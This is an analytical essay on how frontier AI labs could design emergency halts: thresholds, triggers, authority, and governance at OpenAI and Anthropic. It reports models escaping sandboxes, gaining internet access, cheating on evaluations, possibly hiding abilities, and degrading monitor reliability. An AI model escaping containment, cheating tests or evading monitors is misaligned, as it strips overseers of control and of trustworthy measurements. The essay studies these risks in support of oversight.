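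The same thing can happen with an AI model. If employees and customers expect the lab never to switch it off, they will move all their work onto it and keep no alternative. Suppose this increases the loss a halt would cause from 1 unit to 5. The lab's threshold then rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, even if it counts all the loss to others. Newman recommends making it clear that any advanced AI may be shut down, so that people do not rely on it for critical systems. A credible warning would reduce the loss from a later halt.

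Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments also depends on timing. Someone who expects dangerous abilities soon and someone who thinks they will never arrive can sign the same conditional promise, because the doubter expects it to require little beyond testing. After a bad test result, they may no longer be able to agree. The promise also gives the lab a date to work towards, so if it expects a dangerous ability within a certain number of years, it can start hiring and building defences now. He concedes that preparing for models that do not yet exist is inherently difficult, but thinks it may be necessary if dangerous abilities can emerge quickly and safeguards take a long time to develop.

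### What staff need to know beforehand

Inside a company, the first person to see a problem is often an engineer with no say over strategy, and she weighs a halt differently from the chief executive. Suppose she counts 1% of the loss from a disaster (10 units in the earlier example) and 1% of the company's loss from halting (0.01 units). Her threshold for halting is still 0.1%, because both losses shrink by the same proportion. But if she also expects to lose a promotion or her colleagues' goodwill by stopping the work, and values that at 0.5 units, her threshold rises to 0.51 ÷ 10, or 5.1%. A believable promise of protection would bring it back to 0.1%.

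An engineer has to know about the promise before the emergency. If she has to ask during an incident whether a stop is allowed, she loses time, and the person she asks may be the manager whose project she wants to interrupt. Permission alone was not enough for the commuters at Davis station, who were allowed to press the escalator button. The engineer also needs to know what a stop will do to her team's deadlines and bonuses, and which senior person will defend her if the alarm turns out to be false, as it nearly always will by the earlier calculation.

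Competition makes this harder. In comments that akrolsmir copied, Jeremy Hadfield, who works at Anthropic, writes that the relentless pace pressures labs to cut corners on safety. A written rule will not remove that pressure, but it gives an employee something to cite when a manager asks her to wait until after the launch.

### Wrong thresholds and needless halts

People who write thresholds years ahead will get some of them wrong. When Anthropic set out its first safety levels, it defined the early ones in detail but deliberately left the later ones undefined, because it found safeguards for models several generations away much harder to specify. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, strongly favours preparing in advance, but in her comment on the July letter she warns against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risk.

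Stock exchanges also made this mistake. They first set their limits in points of the Dow Jones index, and the lowest was 250 points, a fall of about 12% in 1988. By October 1997, the index had more than tripled, but the lowest limit had risen only to 350 points. On October 27, a fall of about 4.5% was enough to stop trading, and a second limit closed the market early. The halt procedure had worked, and the exchanges corrected the thresholds the following spring by switching to percentages.

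A lab can decide who may stop a model, and how, without knowing which danger will come first. Karnofsky notes that many threats call for the same safeguards, such as strong protection for a model's weights, which may also help against dangers nobody has thought of. But he does not think commitments suit every risk, since harm that builds up through many small incidents may be easier to handle as it appears.

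According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He supported the February 2026 rewrite, in which Anthropic withdrew its original pledge to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place (described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). His change of mind is a stronger argument against long, open-ended pauses, which could let rivals overtake a lab, than against an emergency halt of a few days. In a halt that short, the lab gives up little of its position and mainly needs to know what to do first.

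Rules can also cause the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced trading halts with limits of 5% and 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night and acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt shuts them out. A research team close to the threshold for a halt might similarly hurry to finish its largest experiments.

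A team that wants to stay below a threshold might also game the test. A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers work to get its best performance, so the team can put in less effort. Outside testers make this more difficult, as do triggers based on what a model has actually done.

The simplest way to limit losses from needless halts is to make the first halt short. If the lab loses 0.1 units from a one-day halt, the halt is worth ordering at a risk of 0.01%, a tenth of the earlier threshold. The lab will have more false alarms but lose less from each. With twelve needless one-day halts a year, it would lose 1.2 units, slightly more than from one full halt. The lab can't halt too often, though, because staff who sit through an alarm every week will stop believing the alarms.

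### Judgement on the day, and lines that move

People deciding during an emergency will know things that nobody knew when they wrote the rule, such as which model is involved, what it did and whether anyone has a fix. A rule written without this information will sometimes stop the wrong thing. But the people on duty will get the information while under the pressures described above, and those best placed to interpret it often have the most to lose from a halt.

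A protocol can combine a rule with judgement by having the rule start a short halt automatically and letting people decide whether to extend it. Stock exchanges do something similar when they give traders fifteen minutes to think. After an automatic halt, the people who want to carry on have to show that it is safe, whereas at NASA the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe. People should still be free to stop something that no rule covers, since the people who write the rules will not have thought of everything.

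Labs may also reinterpret a line once they have crossed it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise that someone might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' aims, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. The post argues that models have since done or nearly done all of these things, so companies should behave as if they had made the promise. It dismisses disputes over whether a model has technically met each condition, arguing that labs should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous.

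The post's author chose these conditions knowing that models had already met them, so they are weak evidence of what anyone would have promised in 2020. The condition about agents would also have stopped work on ordinary coding assistants, so the example equally supports the complaint that early thresholds are often wrong. A lab that changes a threshold may be making excuses, or it may have learned that the old one was wrong.

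Timing helps to tell these apart. A lab that revises a threshold before any of its models comes near it, and publishes its reasons, has probably learned something, but outsiders have good reason to be suspicious if the lab revises it in the week a model crosses it. A protocol can therefore apply a looser threshold only to models whose training has not yet begun. If a model has already crossed the old threshold, the lab halts work on it before debating the threshold.

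## Which evidence should trigger a halt

A lab can halt first and argue about the threshold later only if its staff can tell when a model has crossed one. Five kinds of evidence could start a halt: a capability threshold, a test result far above the lab's own forecast, a rise in the speed of AI research, dangerous behaviour, and the loss of the ability to measure these. Labs have written most about capability thresholds, but in 2026 incidents stopped more work than thresholds did.

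### Capability thresholds

Testers check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by trying to get the best performance out of it. For each automated test, OpenAI decides in advance which score would suggest that the model has crossed the threshold. Specialists may then run slower checks, such as laboratory studies, and a panel of senior staff judges all the evidence. A high score therefore leads to further review, and any halt has to wait for the panel's judgment.

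OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High significantly increases an existing danger, and one rated Critical creates a new kind of danger. If a model is rated Critical, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards and security controls. Read literally, this would let OpenAI end the halt once it had described those measures, before putting them in place, although its framework elsewhere also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

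A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and the Critical one extremely high. It pointed out that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work.

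The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry measures. Some further commitments apply only when Anthropic is confident that competitors are doing the same. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

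The table compares these policies with the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025. Companies often revise such documents, so the three frameworks may have changed by December 2026.

| Company and date of text | What crosses the line | What the company then does | Is a halt required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical ability in any of three areas | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Yes |
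| Anthropic, July 2026 | Any of four thresholds | Strengthens safeguards and publishes its assessment of the risk | No, but it may pause |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A "critical capability level", for example in cyberattacks | Holds back general release until it has approved a safety case | For release; training is left to its judgement |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stops development | Yes |
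| xAI, August 2025 | A judgement that leaving a system running would unjustifiably raise the risk of catastrophe | Shuts the system down temporarily | Yes, once xAI has made that judgement |

xAI's 2025 framework covers systems that are already running, so Perez's claim that no frontier framework does this looks too broad. Meta's condition for halting development is hard to meet, because Meta could keep developing a model that merely makes an attack much easier, as long as it didn't release it.

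A capability threshold can help a lab spot danger before a model has done anything wrong, but only danger that somebody foresaw. It can also fail to stop a model that is already causing harm. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Tests can also understate a model's abilities, so OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound.

### What OpenAI did about Astra

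When OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in the Astra model, it paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access. Work that met them could continue.

Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company moved safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold.

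This was less than a halt to all further development. OpenAI could defend it by pointing out that it had not yet concluded Astra was Critical and had named stricter controls the same day. But an outsider who read the framework in 2025 would probably have expected a fuller halt. The framework also said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was still unfinished in mid-August.

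OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. So in practice OpenAI has used a Critical rating to decide how securely it handles a model and who gets access.

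"Cannot rule out" is still a useful standard of proof. OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra was dangerous, whereas NASA's managers had waited for proof that the *Challenger* launch was unsafe. Taken literally, though, the standard would stop nearly everything, because testers can rarely rule out an ability completely. A lab could instead ask its testers how likely the model is to have the ability, and halt if they put the chance above, say, 5%.

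### Results far above the forecast

A lab can also treat an unexpectedly high test score as a warning. Before a training run, staff write down the range of scores they expect on each test. If the model scores far above that range, they have misunderstood something about it, and it may have other abilities that nobody has tested for. This trigger can catch a jump in a skill for which the lab never set a threshold.

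A halt trigger based on forecasts needs a margin, because some scores will exceed their forecasts by chance. Suppose a lab runs 40 tests and forecasts a range for each, with a 2.5% chance that the score lands above it. Even if the forecasts are perfect, an average of one score per model will land above its range. Before halting, the lab could require surprisingly high scores on several unrelated tests, or a lead of at least six months over the trend. OpenAI's o1-mini would have met the six-month condition at its release, though not by Epoch's later estimate.

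A halt triggered by surprise will not catch steady progress into danger, such as a model that becomes able to help build a weapon exactly when the lab expected it to. Forecasters can also avoid a halt by choosing wide ranges, so they should not work on the project that would be halted. OpenAI already uses surprise to trigger testing, a weaker response than a halt. Minor updates normally skip its full testing process, but an update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability must go through it.

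### A rise in the speed of AI research

Forethought and Anthropic both propose monitoring the pace of AI research, but they measure different things. Forethought measures software progress, which includes better algorithms, tools and prompts. Its alarm threshold is double the 2020–23 pace, and its danger line is triple. Anthropic measures progress in overall capability, which also depends on the supply of chips. It considers its threshold met if capability is advancing twice as fast as it would without much help from AI, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and progress looks likely to accelerate further.

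Anthropic gives an example that makes the two comparable. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together they give:

3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective compute

At double speed, the lab would make two years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Now suppose that computing power still grows threefold but algorithms improve at three times their usual pace:

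3 × 3³ = 81

In this example, Forethought's tripled software pace roughly matches Anthropic's doubled overall pace. The match is not exact because the two baselines come from different periods. Forethought's alarm would go off earlier, when the pace of software progress had doubled and effective compute was growing 27-fold a year, one and a half times the normal overall pace.

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold than Anthropic. Its Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means four, the lab would make as much progress while confirming the acceleration as it would in 20 months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI promises to halt at that point, while Anthropic makes no such promise for its lower threshold.

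Measuring how fast capabilities improve can reveal danger even if no single model crosses a threshold, because safeguards may fall behind a fast series of modest improvements. But it will miss improvement in a narrow skill, such as breaking into networks, if overall progress stays normal. It is also slow, and staff may disagree about what caused an acceleration. Forethought proposes that a lab pause at least temporarily while it works out whether AI was the cause. The lab could settle this with staff surveys and randomised trials in which only some researchers use the AI.

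To check for a sudden acceleration, Forethought suggests testing a model on ten research tasks. If the model can't do five of them alone, the lab could argue that the model won't greatly speed up research. If the model passes but the lab still doubts that it would speed up research that much, a few employees could use it in a trial while development stays paused. If the lab then decides to continue, it would review that decision every month for six months.

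Anthropic has since adopted a delay that applies whether or not staff have measured an acceleration. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. The wait is experimental, and other uses of the model can continue during it.

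### Dangerous behaviour

An incident trigger depends on what a model has done, such as escaping its sandbox, tampering with a monitor or attacking another company. Staff do not have to work out whether the model tried its best on a test. They also do not have to settle its motives, so they avoid the dispute over whether the Hugging Face agents were only cheating on an exercise.

Immediately after that incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might have internet access. On September 20, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This halt was broader than the one on August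 7, even though nobody had reported serious damage.

One reason may be that a breach shows a specific safeguard has failed. If one model can get through a gap in the network, others can too, so it makes sense to stop them until engineers close the gap. A capability rating leaves more room to argue that existing safeguards are adequate.

An incident can trigger a halt only after the model has acted, and in the worst case that incident is also the disaster. A lab therefore needs to count attempts and near misses as triggers, such as a model probing a locked network without getting in. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the interviewer Rob Wiblin summarises lectures in which Christiano (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. By this account, the main differences were that the agents did not see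 humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. If he is right, a lab that waited for agents to show those two traits would have very little time left.

Monitors may also miss bad behaviour or wrongly flag ordinary work. The lab has to list in advance the acts that would justify a halt, and it should favour acts that software can record, such as a connection to a forbidden address. OpenAI already expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot quickly clear an alarm about a critical security boundary.

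### Losing the ability to measure

All the triggers so far depend on measurements, and some of these are becoming less reliable. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Its assessments were more subjective than it wanted. The company responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, but did not treat the difficulty as a reason to halt.

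METR ran into a similar problem in June 2026, when it estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. From the same set of answers, it obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A lab that had promised to halt at 40 hours would have continued work under the first estimate and stopped under the other two.

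The lab could have reduced the problem by deciding beforehand how to score cheating, but any single rule would hide whether the model was unable to do the task honestly or had found a shortcut it didn't need. A cautious protocol would use the highest reading to start a short halt and require people to examine the cheating before work resumed. A wide gap between readings could also trigger a halt by itself.

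Labs also monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects this to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI now evaluates how reliably monitors can detect a model's mistakes and unsafe actions, during training and before deployment. A lab could base a halt trigger on this kind of evaluation. For example, staff could plant 100 forbidden actions in a set of logs and halt if the monitors found fewer than 90.

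Poor measurement doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. A model may get full marks on a test because the test is old and easy. If every outdated test caused a halt, a lab would stop constantly, so this trigger should apply only when the lab can't answer the same question with other evidence. The trigger is still worth having, because a model that can recognise a test and hide its ability may not set off any of the others.

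### Tests of the full dangerous task

One way to avoid running out of informative tests is to prepare much harder ones. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that a lab could in principle run within about a year. Most tests at the time used tasks, such as answering questions about biological weapons, that were much easier than causing a real catastrophe. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from dangerous, but passing is only weak evidence that it could guide someone through an entire attack.

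In a limit eval for biological weapons, people with no specialist training would use the model to attempt a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. Researchers would compare their results with those of people who had ordinary reference materials but no access to the model. For cyberattacks, experts would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. If the model did well, the lab should assume there was a strong possibility that it had the dangerous ability, since no more demanding test would be practical.

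Limit evals also help staff design cheaper tests. If a model must be able to plan an experiment before it can guide a novice through one, failing a planning test is good evidence that it would fail the full task. The lab can run the planning test often and run the full trial only on models that pass.

Laboratory trials with human volunteers are too slow to trigger an emergency halt, but they can help a lab decide whether to continue a long one. Realistic cyber tests can also be dangerous, as OpenAI discovered in July, so a lab needs secure containment before running them, even if their purpose is to find out whether such containment is necessary.

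### False alarms and the length of a halt

Even a good test will mostly flag harmless runs if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 1 training run in 500 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. Among 10,000 runs, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 499 of the 9,980 safe runs. The chance that a flagged run is dangerous is:

18 ÷ (18 + 499) ≈ 3.5%

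Catching all 20 dangerous runs would raise the share of alarms that come from dangerous runs to only 3.9%. Reducing false alarms from 5% of safe runs to 0.5% would raise it to about 27%. Fewer false alarms therefore make each alarm much more believable, though the lab also has to worry about the two dangerous runs the test missed.

Whether a flag justifies a halt depends on the cost of stopping. If 1 dangerous run in 100 would cause a disaster without intervention, a flagged run has about a 0.035% chance of causing one. Under the rule p × L > C, with the invented costs used earlier, a one-day halt is worthwhile when that chance is above 0.01%, and a long halt when it is above 0.1%. A single flag therefore justifies a one-day halt but not a long one.

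During that day, staff can run another test. If it is as accurate as the first and independent of it, the results separate the cases clearly:

| Result of the next test | Chance that the run is dangerous | Chance of disaster | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the run | about 39% | about 0.39% | Long halt |
| Does not flag it | about 0.4% | about 0.004% | Resume |

Weak evidence should be enough for a short halt, but a long halt should require stronger evidence. Otherwise the lab will either ignore early warnings or lose weeks to false alarms. A short halt is only useful if someone has a test ready, because halting doesn't reduce the risk unless the lab learns something from it.

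Two tests of one model are rarely independent. A model that hides an ability in one may hide it in the other, and an odd but harmless habit may set off both. The lab will learn more from a different kind of evidence than from a second test. After a high score on a hacking test, for example, it could search the logs for attempted break-ins.

A lab that tested 1,000 runs a year would get about 52 flags, roughly one a week, and fewer than two of them would come from dangerous runs. A single flag should therefore stop only the run that caused it, unless there is evidence that other runs have the same problem.

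### Telling people and stopping work

A reporting threshold is the level of evidence at which a lab has to tell someone about a danger, and a halting threshold is the level at which it has to stop. Reporting thresholds can be lower because an unnecessary report usually does less harm than an unnecessary halt. Early reports also give other people time to check the evidence before the lab has to decide whether to halt.

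The thresholds in Anthropic's current policy work mostly as reporting thresholds. Its plan for the automated research threshold includes better security, extensive logs of development work and published risk reports with outside review, none of which stops a training run. California's frontier AI law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it doesn't set a capability level at which they must halt. OpenAI (2026) explains how it meets such laws in a separate document. Its promise to halt at Critical appears in the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond those laws.

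A lab can report a danger promptly and still put off the decision to stop. OpenAI told the public about Astra the day after it reached its conclusion, yet some work on the model continued. A protocol can link the threshold for reporting to the threshold for halting with a deadline. For example, if a lab reports that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, work on the model could stop automatically after 14 days unless the lab produces better evidence.

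## Who may order a halt

An engineer who sees a danger may lose time finding someone with the authority to stop the work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed published design for avoiding that delay, though it is meant for a project run by the US government rather than a company.

### Halts from below and from above

Suppose a junior engineer sees a model trying to break out of its training environment. Under this design, the halt would go as follows:

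1. The engineer tells a duty contact to stop the training run. Nobody else has to agree first.
2. Within the hour, she sends a written justification to two teams, one that audits the project's safety practices and one that estimates its risks.
3. If the threat looks credible, the board and a senior government official hear about it within several more hours.
4. The longer the halt lasts, the more senior the person who must approve it. If nobody resolves the concern lower down, the board decides whether to resume training or extend the halt.

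Hastings-Woodhouse offers the time limits only as examples. Senior staff take turns as duty contact and do not interact with the model during their turn, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it.

Leaders can also order a halt, since they may know of dangers that engineers do not, such as a rival state threatening to respond to the project. The president could stop training at once, but he too would have to go through the duty contact. He would have no remote switch because the data centres would, for security, have no connection to outside networks.

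Every halt therefore depends on one person being awake and reachable. A lab that copied the design would need a second contact on call and a rule for when to try them. It would also have to prevent AI from handling the contact's messages. If an assistant built on the suspect model summarises his email, the model can alter a warning before he reads it.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US government system that gives messages about grave threats priority over all others. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any official could write such a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it to its recipients.

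### The same design in a private company

A company could copy the first-hour steps of this design within days, because they need only a rota, a phone number and a rule. The later steps are harder to copy. In the government project, an act of Congress would give the board power over training, and its members would be technical experts on AI risk. In a company, shareholders or whoever else controls the votes choose the directors. Many directors have a business background, and the chief executive whose project has stopped is often a director too. The audit and risk teams usually work for the same chief executive.

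The design also mainly covers training runs. A company has test systems, internal agents and paying customers as well, and the harm from a mistaken halt varies greatly among them. Stopping a training run for an hour wastes an hour of computing plus the restart time, while cutting off customers for an hour could interrupt work in hospitals and banks. A company could let any technical employee stop training, tests and internal agents, and leave customer services to an executive on call. That executive would need a deadline for answering so that an employee who asks for a halt isn't left waiting.

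### Workplaces where anyone can stop the work

On a Toyota production line, any worker who suspects a fault can pull the andon cord. The first pull calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. Workers can therefore raise small doubts with little disruption.

The best-known evidence for the cord comes from a car plant in Fremont, California. General Motors closed it in 1982, and two years later it reopened as a joint venture under Toyota's management, with mostly the same workers. Within about a year it went from one of General Motors' worst plants for quality to its best. When Toyota introduced the cord, it also changed training, job security and the way managers treated workers, so nobody can say how much the cord contributed. General Motors later tried similar methods at its plant in Van Nuys,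 where managers still wanted the line to keep moving, and got much poorer results.

Everyone aboard the oil rig *Deepwater Horizon* had stop-work authority, which let them stop a job they thought unsafe. On April 20, 2010, the crew misread signs in a pressure test that gas was entering the well. Nobody stopped the work, and eleven people died. In a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier, 46% had said that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

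US rules now require offshore operators to let all personnel stop work, without fear of reprisal, when they see an imminent danger. Each facility must also have one person with ultimate authority, who decides when the danger has passed and records the decision to resume. This resembles Hastings-Woodhouse's design, in which many people can order a halt but few can lift it. But a rule about imminent danger would not have helped the *Deepwater Horizon* crew, because they thought the well was under control. An AI engineer who sees a puzzling log may also fail to recognize an imminent danger.

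Airlines had a problem with junior crew, who often noticed an error but failed to press the point. In 1977, at Tenerife, a KLM captain began his take-off while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear, the captain said that it was, and the engineer let the matter drop. The collision killed 583 people. Airlines later developed crew resource management, which trains junior officers to challenge the captain and captains to listen. In 2001, the psychologist Eduardo Salas and his colleagues reviewed 58 studies and found that the training generally improved attitudes and often behaviour, but they could not establish that it had reduced accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse credits it with revolutionising aviation safety, which is a stronger claim than the research supports.

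Before lift-off, the launch team polls each station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, so controllers don't have to be assertive to stop a launch. As *Who Can Say No?* puts it, "Nobody has to win the argument." A lab could hold the same poll before it starts a training run or gives a model new access. But a poll helps only the people it includes. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch worked for a contractor, and their managers answered for them.

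The law gives workers less power to stop work than any of these practices. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, from which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. Their foreman sent them home without pay and reprimanded them in writing. The Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that protects employees who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to call an inspector. The rule did not entitle the men to shut down the factory, which even federal inspectors need a court order to do. Similarly, an AI engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous run does not stop it, and the rule might not protect her, because the danger is mostly to other people.

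### Who holds the power in the labs now

Under Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on development and deployment. The officer, an employee, oversees and interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. The two inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after approving a risk report. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers already create. In its analysis of an earlier 2026 version, GovAI suggested that Anthropic could also require the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level.

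The trust is independent and has no financial stake in Anthropic. Its members include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and, since October, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. It can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found nothing in the company's prospectus that lets it dismiss the chief executive directly. To stop a training run against his wishes, the trust would have to persuade the board or replace directors until the board agreed. This could work in a dispute that lasts weeks but would probably be too slow for an emergency that unfolds in hours.

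Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. The board's two-member safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

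OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, on the advice of an internal safety group. The board can reverse it. OpenAI published new rules in November 2026, so some of these duties may have been reassigned. Separately, the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. This power comes from undertakings OpenAI gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by the foundation. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

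The committee oversees both development and deployment, but the only halt power stated in the undertakings is over releases. This matters because a model can escape or attack someone during training, months before anyone proposes to release it.

| Who | Power over a release | Power over training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide | Decide |
| Anthropic's board | Must approve in one special case; otherwise hears afterwards | The same |
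| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approves in the same special case; can replace most directors | The same |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides, subject to reversal by the board | The same |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt it | Can require safety measures; no stated power to halt |

Other labs say less about who may order a halt. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves approval of a general release to a corporate governance body, Meta's leaves it to a leadership team, and xAI's assigns "risk owners" to deal with particular dangers.

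This September, OpenAI's leaders halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after the company's researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later delayed the first stage of training for his company's next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident had prompted the delay. Leaders had time to discuss both decisions, so they are little evidence of who could stop a run in the middle of the night. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to having procedures for incidents, but these are internal, so outsiders cannot tell whether a junior engineer could use them.

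### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A body with undisputed authority can still be unable to enforce its decisions. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which controlled the company and had every right to dismiss its chief executive, removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

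Newman's essay in Second Thoughts treats Altman's removal as an emergency button that OpenAI's board pressed and then had to release. The board could remove the chief executive, but it could not run the company without the staff. Senior employees were about to sell shares in a deal that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's departure put the sale at risk. Newman also repeats a rumour that three directors acted quickly and in secret because they feared a fourth would change his mind. They had not won over key people or prepared a convincing explanation.

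A reader commented on the essay that Newman had the lesson backwards. The reader argued that many people supported the board at first because they assumed Altman had done something bad, and stopped only when no real reason emerged. On this view, switching off a dangerous AI would work if the people who did it had a good reason.

Later evidence partly supports the reply. The directors had reasons for removing Altman. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, testified in 2025 that he had sent colleagues a 52-page memo of complaints about Altman, and another, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board. But the public and most of the staff heard none of this during the five days when it could have affected the outcome. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required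 his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision, so the episode doesn't show how staff would react to a halt over a dangerous model.

The OpenAI board's removal of Altman shows why the written justification in Hastings-Woodhouse's design matters. People who lose out from a halt will immediately ask for the reason, and the person who ordered it needs something to show them. The board also had no direct way to stop a model. It could have removed Altman and appointed someone willing to give the order, but that would have turned a technical question into a fight over who ran the company. A board with a standing power to stop a particular run could use it without dismissing anyone.

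### How widely to share the power

Suppose five engineers see the same alarming logs, and each has a 30% chance of acting on them. If only one of them has the authority to halt the run, the chance of a halt is 30%. If all five have it and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The real figure would be lower, because each of them may wait for another to act, as the commuters at Davis station did. Giving many people the authority to order a halt still removes some reasons for staying silent, because the engineer does not have to find the right manager or convince someone whose bonus depends on the run.

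A lab's leaders have the largest financial stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, including some options, so he loses about $245 million on paper for each dollar the share price falls. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the personal incentive but does not remove the pressure from investors and staff.

The main drawback of letting many people order a halt is that some halts will be needless. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, one member's mistake is enough to make the group act, so larger groups act wrongly more often. Suppose a lab gives the power to 400 people, and each stops a run needlessly once in 20 years, for a total of 20 needless halts a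 year. If a halt lapses after an hour unless a senior person extends it, the lab loses 20 hours of work a year, plus the time needed to restart. If each halt lasted a week, the lab would have a run stopped for more than a third of the year.

The same reasoning is also a reason to let only a few people end a halt. If any one of 400 people could end it, it would end as soon as the most optimistic of them thought it was safe.

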